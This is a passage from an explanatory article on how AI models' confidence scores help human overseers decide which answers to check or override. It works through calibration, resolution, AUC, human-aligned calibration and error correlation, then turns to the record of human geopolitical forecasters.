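Hoessly uses the test to explain two ways miscalibration does harm. If a model understates the risk of error, the unflagged group can contain so many errors that the overseer would have done better to check everything, as with C at L = 50. If a model overstates the risk, the overseer flags too many sound answers. If B had stated 60% instead of 95% for its upper group, an overseer with L = 3 would have checked all 1,000 answers, for a total loss of 1,000, compared with 600 for checking nothing. Calibration at every stated value rules out both failures in expectation, but Hoessly points out that it isn't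 necessary for avoiding them. C is miscalibrated, yet at L = 10 using its stated confidence still beats both checking everything and checking nothing.

### A fixed number of checks

An overseer with a fixed amount of time can ignore the threshold and start with the least confident answers, as in the earlier example of 300 checks. C does as well as B for any number of checks, since only the order of the confidence values matters.

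| Checks | Errors found with A | Errors found with B or C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 20 | about 55 |
| 300 | about 60 | 165 |
| 500 | about 100 | about 175 |

An overseer still needs calibrated confidence to decide when to stop checking. Going by B's stated 95%, the overseer would correctly expect to find ten more errors by raising the number of checks from 300 to 500, but would expect only two going by C's 99%.

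### Resolution and reliability as costs

The terms of the Brier score are averages of these losses over all possible thresholds. If a missed error counts as a loss of 1, a check counts as a loss of c, where c is the threshold 1/L. An overseer who checks a right answer loses c more than someone who knows which answers are wrong. An overseer who accepts a wrong answer loses 1 − c more, because the informed person would have checked it and lost only c.

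Suppose an answer has a stated chance of error q. If it is right, the overseer wastes c at every threshold c below q, which adds up to q²/2. If it is wrong, the overseer wastes 1 − c at every threshold above q, which adds up to (1 − q)²/2. Both totals are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average avoidable loss when every threshold between 0 and 1 has equal weight. Tammet and colleagues and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) both give this interpretation.

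The same calculation shows how Murphy's terms relate to costs. B saves nothing compared with A when the threshold is below 5% or above 55%. Between these values, the saving per answer rises linearly to 0.105 at a threshold of 20%, then falls linearly to zero. Plotted against the threshold, the saving forms a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.105. Twice its area is 0.0525, which is B's resolution. C taken at face value costs more than B only at thresholds between 1% and 5% or between 30% and 55%. Twice the area under a plot of that extra cost is 0.0199, which is C's reliability term.

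Resolution sets the maximum value of stated confidence, averaged over all thresholds. Reliability is the part of this value that an overseer loses by applying a fixed threshold to the stated figures. An overseer who compares the model with another source also loses some of it, but one who only ranks the answers loses none.

The Brier score weights every threshold equally, which suits few real overseers. Half the weight goes to those who would rather miss one error than make two checks, and 90% goes to those who would rather miss one error than make ten. Someone reviewing drug doses or legal filings may have a threshold of 1% or less, and a model's Brier score shows very little about its value to them.

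Plotting the avoidable loss at every threshold gives a more informative comparison. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls this plot a Murphy diagram and traces such plots back to Thompson and Brier in 1955. If one forecast's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecast is better for every user. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much the user loses from each kind of error.

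Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found such a crossing in forecasts of solar flares. They compared several agencies' forecasts over 577 days, using a version of Murphy's decomposition that sets the bins automatically. Like model A, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast is well calibrated but poor at sorting. The forecast from Trinity College Dublin is more like model C.

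| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

Without recalibration, the Korean forecast has the better Brier score. But the Dublin forecast served users better if their thresholds were up to about 30%, and the Korean one did if their thresholds were above 50%. Recalibration would give Dublin the better Brier score, at least on the days used to fit the recalibration.

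Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that a calibration score doesn't test expertise, because a forecaster can always make it as small as they like. They describe a procedure that corrects any forecaster's calibration as the forecasts come in, without losing the value of how the forecasts sort cases.

Testing at a single threshold can also hide miscalibration. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that combines two independent reports on whether an answer is faulty. The correct formula multiplies the odds from the two reports, while simpler ones, such as averaging, give probabilities that are too close to 50%. At a threshold of 50%, all these formulas led to the same decisions. At 20%, one simpler formula had an avoidable loss of 0.182 per answer, compared with 0.165 for the correct one.

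### When one forecaster is better for every overseer

Sometimes one source of confidence is at least as good as another however the overseer weighs the effort of checking against the harm of missing an error. Statisticians call the first source sufficient for the second. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) defines one forecaster as sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts can produce forecasts that are statistically just like the second one's, using random draws if necessary.

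In symbols, let f₁(x | θ) be how often the first forecaster states x when the outcome is θ (here, right or wrong), and f₂(y | θ) how often the second states y. The first is sufficient for the second if there is a rule h(y | x), giving the probability of replacing x with y, such that

f₂(y | θ) = Σ h(y | x) f₁(x | θ), summed over x, for both outcomes

The rule h can't depend on θ, because the imitator doesn't know whether the answer is right. In Bröcker's description, the imitator has a large archive of the second forecaster's past forecasts, looks up what that forecaster tended to state when the first stated x, and picks one of those values at random. If the imitations match the outcomes as well as the originals did, the first forecaster is sufficient.

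B is sufficient for A, because anyone can replace both of B's figures with 80%. A is not sufficient for B, because A's constant 80% doesn't show which answers should get the lower figure. B and C are sufficient for each other. A forecaster who always states the base rate is at the bottom of this ordering.

If one source of confidence is sufficient for another, an overseer who has the first can always imitate the second and act on the imitation, so their best possible result is at least as good for any value of L. Conversely, one of DeGroot and Fienberg's theorems implies that if one calibrated source does at least as well as another at every threshold, it must be sufficient for the other. Both results assume that the two sources predict the same events. They therefore apply directly to two ways of measuring confidence in the same answers, such as a stated percentage and an internal probe,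 but not to two models that make different errors.

DeGroot and Fienberg stress that the ordering is only partial, because often neither forecaster is sufficient for the other. Suppose another source, D, rates the same 1,000 answers as B. It gives 99% confidence to 500 of them, of which 5 are wrong, and 61% to the other 500, of which 195 are wrong. Both B and D are calibrated.

| | B | D |
|---|---|---|
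| Resolution | 0.0525 | 0.0361 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Cost at L = 3 | 405 | 515 |
| Cost at L = 10 | 650 | 550 |
| Cost at L = 50 | 1,000 | 750 |

B has the better resolution and AUC, and it is the better choice when missing an error is less than about 6.7 times as bad as doing a check. Above that ratio, D is better. B concentrates many errors in a small group, which suits someone who wants to find many errors with few checks. D identifies a large group of answers that are almost all correct, so even an overseer with a threshold of 2% can leave half the answers unchecked.

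Bröcker adds that sufficiency doesn't determine how uncalibrated forecasts rank when people take them at face value. C is sufficient for A, but at L = 50, C costs 2,050 and A costs 1,000.

### High AUC at the wrong threshold

An even higher AUC can be worth nothing to a particular overseer. Suppose a model gives low confidence to 210 answers, 180 of them wrong, and high confidence to 790, 20 of them wrong. Its AUC is 0.93. But 2.5% of its high-confidence answers are wrong, so an overseer with a threshold of 2% still has to check every answer, at a cost of 1,000. D has an AUC of only 0.80 but reduces that overseer's cost to 750.

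The same thing can happen when errors are rare. In the earlier example of a model with B's AUC but only 200 errors in 10,000 answers, about 9% of the low-confidence group is wrong. At L = 10 the threshold is 10%, so checking this group isn't worthwhile, and the best policy is to check nothing. B saves 350 at the same L.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, prove more generally that a score needs a high AUC to be very useful, but that a high AUC doesn't guarantee it will be useful. They measure usefulness by net benefit, which counts the true cases a score flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, summed over a fixed set of thresholds. The highest net benefit a score can have rises with its AUC, but the lowest doesn't depend on AUC. In one of their examples, recalibrating a set of artificial scores raised net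 benefit considerably without changing AUC.

They make a similar point about calibration, which can be good on average but poor near the overseer's threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues connect AUC to the Murphy diagram. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of events caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. For two calibrated forecasts, the ROC curves cross exactly as many times as the cost curves in the Murphy diagram. When the ROC curves cross, as B's and D's do, an overseer can't tell from AUC which forecast is better at their own threshold.

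### Choosing between the model's answer and one's own

So far the alternative to accepting an answer has been a perfect check at a fixed price. Often it is the overseer's own answer, which may also be wrong. Li and Steyvers analyse this choice with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of how people and machines tell signals from noise. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person answers every question and is right with probability h. In the simplest version h is the same for every question, and the person knows it.
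- The AI is right with probability θ. It tends to state higher confidence when it is right.
- The log-odds of the AI's confidence follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ for right answers and μ₀ for wrong ones, and the same standard deviation σ for both. (The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).)
- The person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

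The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. The next section discusses this assumption.

Discrimination is the distance between the means of the two bell curves in standard deviations, d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The person follows the AI when its confidence is above a switch-point c\*, where the AI's chance of being right equals h. By Bayes' rule, the AI's log-odds of being right at confidence c are

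logit θ + (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × [logit c − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2]

Setting this equal to logit h and solving for c gives the switch-point:

logit c\* = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + σ²(logit h − logit θ)/(μ₁ − μ₀)

A more accurate person has a higher switch-point and follows the AI less often. The next step is to find how many answers lie on each side. A share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers have confidence below c\*, where

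r = (logit h − logit θ)/d − d/2

The person uses their own answer below the switch-point and the AI's above it, so the joint accuracy is

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

Joint accuracy depends on the means μ₁ and μ₀ only through d. If the AI raised all its confidence by the same amount in log-odds, c\* would rise by that amount too and joint accuracy would stay the same. So calibration has no effect in the model if the person knows the AI's record.

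For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| AI accuracy | AUC | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 66% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 66% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 66% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.77 |

With an AUC of 0.50, confidence carries no information, and the person does best by always following the AI. With an AUC of 0.89, they keep their own answer on 33% of the questions and are right on 55% of those. On the other 67%, they take the AI's answer, which is right 86% of the time. With perfect discrimination, overall accuracy would be 85%, because the person would use their own answer exactly when the AI was wrong.

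The last row shows what Li and Steyvers call an inversion. An AI that is right 55% of the time, no more often than the person, leads to a better result than one that is right 66% of the time with an AUC of 0.89. The margin is only about 1.5 percentage points, and the less accurate AI needs almost perfect discrimination to achieve it. Li and Steyvers also tested these five combinations with human participants, and a later section describes the results.

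The assumption that the person knows the AI's record matters a great deal. Suppose the 66% AI with an AUC of 0.89 is calibrated at first, and then 2 is added to its log-odds throughout, so that it states 92% where 60% would be correct. A person who knows about the shift still reaches 0.76. Someone who believes the stated figures, and follows the AI whenever its stated confidence is above 55%, reaches only 0.71. The overconfidence lowers their result by about as much as a fall in AUC from 0.89 to 0.76 would. Li and Steyvers accordingly describe their results as an upper bound on what people can achieve.

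They also let the person's confidence vary from question to question and found the same pattern, including inversions. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* applies the framework to a real image-classification dataset and reports that better discrimination by either the AI or the person can improve joint decisions.

Discrimination can help even a person who is guessing. Someone guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. With the 66% AI at an AUC of 0.99, the formula gives that person a joint accuracy of 0.73, because even a guess is better than an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Li and Steyvers say that a person performing at chance should always defer to the AI, in which case joint accuracy is the AI's accuracy and discrimination adds nothing. But their example is a person who is right 1% of the time, which is far below chance on most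 multiple-choice tests.

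## When the overseer has a judgement of their own

Li and Steyvers's formula assumes that a person is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when the AI is right. But people and models often fail on the same cases, such as a blurred scan or a badly worded question. In those cases, the person can't improve the answer even if the model's low confidence leads them to check it. An overseer with their own opinion gains most if the model's confidence is low where the model is wrong and they are right. AUC doesn't measure this because it is calculated without the person's answers.

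### Two models with the same AUC

Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes/no questions. Half are in their own field, and they get 90% of those right. They guess on the other half and get 50% right, so they are right 700 times in all.

Models E and F answer the same 1,000 questions. Each states 95% confidence on 600 answers and 60% on the other 400, and both are perfectly calibrated, so each is right 810 times and has an AUC of 0.77. The only difference is that E's 60% answers are all on questions inside the overseer's field, while F's are all on questions outside it.

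| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 600 answers at 95%: model right | 570 | 570 |
| Same questions: person right | 340 | 500 |
| 400 answers at 60%: model right | 240 | 240 |
| Same questions: person right | 360 | 200 |
| Best joint result | 930 | 810 |

With E, the person should follow the model when its stated confidence is 95% and use their own answer when it is 60%, for a total of 930. With F, even the low-confidence answers are better than guesses, so the person should follow the model every time, and their own judgement adds nothing.

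A person who knows only that their average accuracy is 70% would override either model when it states 60% confidence, expecting to get 570 + 280 = 850 right. They would get 930 right with E but only 770 with F, fewer than F gets alone. The two models have identical calibration, resolution and Brier scores, so the person could not use these measures to foresee the difference.

### Human-aligned calibration

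As common sense suggests, the best rules for E and F never give a model less weight when its confidence is higher. But *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that for some calibrated models, no such rule is best.

In their causal model, the AI and the person both see some facts about a case, and the person may also see facts the AI doesn't, such as how a patient looks in the consulting room. From everything they see, the person forms a view, h, of how likely the answer is to be "yes", at a few rough levels such as low, middle and high. The AI states its probability of "yes", b. The person then uses h and b to make a decision, and the value of that decision depends on the true answer. Both h and b are event forecasts, which can also be read as answers when the question is yes/no.

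Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person uses a monotone rule. If they decide "yes" at one pair of confidence values, their own and the AI's, they also decide "yes" when either value is higher and neither is lower. The paper proves that in infinitely many situations, every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence levels are in the right order.

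The proof starts from a small example with three levels for each party. The example leaves two probabilities open, and setting them to 20% and 80% gives the table below. Each filled cell shows how often the answer is "yes" for that combination of levels. The six combinations with filled cells are equally common, and the others never occur.

| Person's view | AI states 40% | AI states 50% | AI states 80% |
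|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" unlikely | 20% | – | – |
| Unsure | 20% | 80% | – |
| "Yes" likely | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The columns average 40%, 50% and 80%, so the AI is calibrated. The rows average 20%, 50% and 60%, so the person's levels are in the right order. The best rule is to decide "yes" in the three cells at 80%, which is right 80% of the time. But this rule isn't monotone. When the AI states 50%, the rule gives "yes" if the person is unsure and "no" if the person thinks "yes" is likely. The best monotone rule gives "yes" in both cases and is right 70% of the time. Either party alone would be right 60% of the time, so the monotone rule still helps, but it achieves only half of the possible gain.

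The AI's 50% is correct on average but wrong for each group of cases when they are split by the person's view. Better modelling of the shared facts doesn't necessarily remove this error. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the error can arise even if the AI states the exact probability given everything it has access to, because the person may know something the AI doesn't.

Their remedy is a condition called human-alignment:

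P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The condition is that "yes" never becomes less common when the person's view, the AI's probability or both go up. If this holds, some monotone rule is optimal. If violations are no larger than α (ignoring a small share of cases), some monotone rule comes within a fixed multiple of α of the optimum. The multiple is 2.5 if a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

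One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's view. In the table, the AI would then state 20% or 80% depending on the cell, and a person who followed it would be right 80% of the time. However, the AI needs the person's view before it can state its own probability.

Alignment makes a sensible rule sufficient, but an aligned AI can still be uninformative. For example, an AI that only repeated the person's own probability would be perfectly aligned but would give them no new information.

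### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on existing data from 471 US participants, who made 15,063 predictions before and after seeing an AI's probability. The four tasks were dating paintings, spotting sarcasm in online comments, recognising US cities in photographs and judging from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. As the theory assumes, participants moved further towards "yes" when the AI's probability was higher.

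Advice improved people's AUC, a measure of how well they told "yes" cases from "no" cases, on every task, but people with advice beat the AI alone only on cities, the best-aligned task. This fits the theory, but the size of the shortfall on the other tasks doesn't. The average alignment violation was 20 times as large for the census task as for paintings, yet people with advice almost matched the AI on the census task (79.9% against 80.0%) and fell well short on paintings (82.0% against 86.7%). The tasks also differ in many ways besides alignment, and the paper includes a warning to treat its conclusions with caution.

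*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that varied alignment within one task, a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile, stated how likely a card drawn at random from the pile was to be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. They earned £0.12 for each point.

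The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it stated, half the piles were somewhat redder than that and half somewhat less red. The researchers changed its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. The low-alignment group saw too few red cards from piles redder than the AI's stated probability, and too many from piles less red than it. A second group saw the opposite bias, and a third saw unbiased samples. A fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the low-alignment group's, but the AI's probabilities were multicalibrated on data from 302 of the recruits.

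| Cards shown | AI's probabilities | Largest alignment violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | original | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | original | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | original | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | multicalibrated | 0.12 |

The researchers counted how often each participant's final guess was correct, meaning the colour more common in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the correct colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. When the first guess was correct, their final guess was correct 1 or 2 points less often than the low-alignment group's. Multicalibration raised the rate of correct final guesses by 2 points in both cases, but the evidence was strong only when the first guess was correct.

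The 2-point effect is the better guide to what a developer could achieve by adjusting an AI's confidence. The 15-point comparison kept the AI the same and changed what people saw, so it shows how much the relationship between the two sources of information matters. The theorem about monotone rules doesn't explain the 15-point effect. In the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) calculated the accuracy of the best monotone rule for each group and found hardly any difference between groups. They observed that the AI and the participant's first guess disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave people more opportunities to correct themselves.

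### Error correlation and the 2026 bounds

Error correlation measures whether two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is the ordinary correlation between two 0/1 variables, one equal to 1 when the person is wrong and the other when the model is wrong. If the person's and model's errors are unrelated within each kind of question, the correlation is −0.16 with model E and +0.16 with model F.

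Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a threshold for this correlation. Below it, some rule that combines the two answers and their confidence can beat the better member, and above it none can. The threshold is

ρ\* ≈ e\*(a₋ − a\* + a\*a₋) / (e_H e_M)

where a\* and a₋ are the accuracies of the better and worse member, e\* is the better member's error rate, and e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine. For two members with the same accuracy a, close to 50%, the paper simplifies the threshold to a. Its example is two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. They could gain from combining their opinions if their errors correlate at 0.40, but not at 0.80.

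Discrimination enters through d, the distance between a judge's average signal on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, in standard deviations. The paper calls d metacognitive sensitivity, but as defined it measures discrimination between events, not between right and wrong answers. If the two judges' values differ by Δd and their error correlation is below the threshold, the paper bounds the gain in accuracy by

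Δd / (2√π √(1 + Δd²)) ≤ gain ≤ √(2/π) √(Δd e\*)

These results assume yes/no questions and signals that follow bell curves with equal spread. They cover only rules that combine existing answers and confidence, so a discussion that produces a new answer could do better. The threshold formula also assumes accuracy near 50%, which excludes most systems anyone would deploy. When both members have accuracy a, the threshold is a²/(1 − a), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, when accuracy is above 62%. The radiologists are already outside the range where the simplified formula holds. The lower bound on the gain also fails at high accuracy. With Δd = 1 it gives a gain of at least 20 percentage points, which is impossible if the better member is already right 90% of the time.

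"Impossible" also seems too strong for equally good judges. With bell-curve signals and "yes" and "no" equally common, a judge's accuracy is Φ(d/2). If two such judges' signals have correlation r, adding the signals multiplies d by √(2/(1 + r)), which improves accuracy for any r below 1. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and r = 0.97, their errors correlate at about 0.83, above the supposed threshold of 0.8, but together they can reach 80.2%, a negligible gain.

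The paper's data also fit this weaker reading. The paper tested the threshold on human-AI pairs classifying photographs into 16 categories, using data from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gains also rose with Δd, from 2.1 points in the third of pairs with the most similar values to 5.8 in the third with the most different. The counts are puzzling because they total 4,000, and 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900 pairs. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than the exact threshold.

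### What one judge adds to another

A more direct approach is to measure how much better decisions could be with both sources than with one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that a signal V adds to an agent's decisions D as

R(D and V) − R(D)

R is the average payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees the listed information and knows how it relates to the truth. If each right answer is worth 1, model E adds 0.93 − 0.70 = 0.23 per question to the person's answers, and model F adds 0.11. The person adds 0.12 per question to model E's answers and nothing to model F's.

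Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One had access to two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and by the new measure it added about 1.8 times as much to people's estimates as the other AI did. But people's errors fell by almost the same amount with either AI, 6.2 percentage points against 6.0. The difference was larger, 6.9 against 5.3, when the display highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. The experiment shows that people can use such information when a display points to it, but it doesn't measure how often an AI has such information in real tasks, because the researchers built the information gap into this one.

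They also applied the measure to data on detecting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so most of the value in the predictions was lost before the final decision.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the benefit of advice as the value it adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. The added value can be large even if each source is of little use alone. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, on its own, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the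 chance rises to 83%, which may be enough to justify treatment when one flag would not be.

The penalty grows when the doctor and the AI draw on the same evidence but the doctor treats their agreement as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues model this with bell-curve signals and measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A fully rational person always gains if the AI has any new evidence. For someone who double-counts, the result depends on the overlap:

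- With low overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a strong one helps.
- With high overlap, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

### The data these conditions need

Alignment, error correlation and added value all depend on both the particular person and the particular AI. Estimating them requires many cases with a record of the correct answer, the AI's confidence and the person's judgement before seeing the AI's answer. An overseer who always sees the AI's answer first leaves no record of that earlier judgement, and replacing either the overseer or the model means collecting new data.

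The card game shows how much data even a simple task can require. After exclusions, the researchers used about 6,200 rounds from 260 people to estimate 20 numbers, five for each of four levels of confidence. They could also use the true share of red cards in each pile, whereas a real overseer sees only whether an answer was right. Even so, the largest alignment violation fell only from 0.20 to 0.12.

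Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration can't replace these data. They consider fixed rules that turn several calibrated probabilities into a yes/no answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is most confident. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party. For example, an AI can be right on nine of the ten answers it gives with 90% confidence and wrong on the only one the person disagrees with. Someone who defers to the AI whenever it is more confident then overrides their own judgement in the one case where it would have helped.

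*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) points out that an organisation can record people's stated confidence and the eventual outcomes, then use them to choose or adjust a model. It acknowledges that people may report their confidence inaccurately, which would distort both the choice and the adjustment.

They also show that alignment reduces how much there is to learn. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, a learner starting from nothing has 40 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of human confidence. Over T decisions, the total loss from learning grows at least as fast as √(40T) in the worst case without alignment, but no faster than about √(4T log T) with it. In simulations on the card-game and four-task data, where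 alignment was imperfect, algorithms that assumed such thresholds still learned faster in seven of eight cases, all except the census task. The learners were algorithms, not people, and they received the correct answer after every decision.

Peng and colleagues identify one arrangement that is safe without joint data. One party decides by default, and the other overrides it only when certain, meaning that its calibrated probability is exactly 0 or 1. An overseer would still need a record of the model's answers to know whether the model is always right when it states 100% confidence.

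## The record of human forecasters

Few intelligence organisations keep a record of how often their forecasts come true. Researchers have partly made up for this by collecting people's probabilities for elections, wars and treaties and checking them against what happened. These forecasts show how good people's calibration and resolution are, and what improves each. But because they are about events, most of them don't directly measure whether people know which of their own answers are wrong.

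By 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected 82,361 forecasts for a study of political experts, according to a 2007 review of his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He compared the experts with simple statistical procedures and with non-experts, some well informed and some not. The main finding, he said, was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident" (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton). The experts did better than undergraduates, but people forecasting outside their specialty did as well as the specialists, and the better statistical models outperformed everyone.

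The better experts differed from the others in their style of thinking. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while his "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, reports that foxes had both better calibration and better discrimination. Even so, Tetlock's best forecasters explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, so their resolution was about a fifth of the uncertainty term.

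Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that these experts had no rewards for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice, and no clear, prompt feedback. Forecasters who had some of these advantages did much better.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

From 2005 to 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit attached numbers to their forecasts, on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Managers reviewed the numbers, but the finished reports left them out. Mandel and Barnes had two outside experts establish what had happened, and scored 1,514 of the forecasts:

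0.074 (Brier score) = 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.016 (reliability)

The resolution of the analysts' forecasts was 76% of uncertainty, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. The AUC was 0.940, so an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't about 94% of the time. Senior analysts had a higher AUC than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909).

The analysts' miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events they called likely happened even more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened even less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that has a single adjustable number, a:

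new forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original forecast, and any a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. This cut the reliability term from 0.016 to 0.0018. Resolution stays the same, so the Brier score improves only from 0.074 to about 0.060. Almost all of the remaining score is uncertainty that the forecasts didn't resolve.

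Mandel and Barnes chose the parameter *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and they warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own records. They also tried a version that uses only the unit's existing scale points, and its reliability term was almost the same (0.0021). But this version turns both 90% and 100% into 100%, and both 10% and 0% into 0%, so readers can't tell near-certain forecasts from certain ones, and a reader who takes 100% literally will not prepare for being wrong.

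The AUC of 0.940 measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, rather than how well they separated the analysts' right answers from their wrong ones. If each forecast is treated as a "yes" or "no" answer, about 94% of the answers were right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer was right is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. The analysts would have had a Brier score of about 0.056 if they had stated 94% confidence in every answer, which is better than their actual score of 0.074.

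Underconfidence accounts for most, but not all, of that shortfall. With perfect recalibration the score would be 0.058, so the resolution about answers is at most about 0.004, allowing for rounding in the published figures. Confidence with such low resolution can still help find errors. For example, the resolution could be this low if a tenth of the answers had lower confidence than the rest and a quarter of the answers in that tenth were wrong. That tenth would then contain about 40% of all the errors.

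In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the Canadian results, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the analysts were comparable to Tetlock's experts. The experts often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the difficulty of each forecast, but Tetlock and Mellers objected that the raters already knew the outcomes.

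The analysts also chose what to forecast and how to word it. About 20% of their numerical forecasts were too vague to tell whether they had come true, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis. Giving them partial credit raised the Brier score to 0.090. A separate check, which counted forecasts without numbers as 50%, raised the score to 0.097. Both scores are still good, so the exclusions can't explain most of the difference from Tetlock's experts.

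Mandel and Barnes think accountability is part of the explanation. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their forecasts anonymously, but the analysts had to defend theirs to managers and sceptical readers. A later survey supports the view that review matters. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials studying at four defence colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. The officials answered quickly and individually, without the consultation and review that the Canadian forecasts went through. The two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of review, but it is evidence against the idea that security professionals are naturally cautious.

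Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. A larger experiment tested whether training can improve resolution as well.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Five university groups recruited volunteers and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, won the tournament and used it to run randomised experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions.

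They tested three methods:

- **Training.** A module of about 45 minutes taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.
- **Teaming.** Some volunteers worked alone, and others shared information and criticised each other's reasoning online in teams of up to 25 (15 in the second year).
- **Tracking.** After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about 2% of the total, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

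The researchers assigned training and teaming at random. In the first year, they divided 1,593 people among nine combinations of training and ways of working, about 177 in each. The second year had 943 people in five groups. The table gives the second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are halved in the table to match the usual scale of 0 to 1.

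| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
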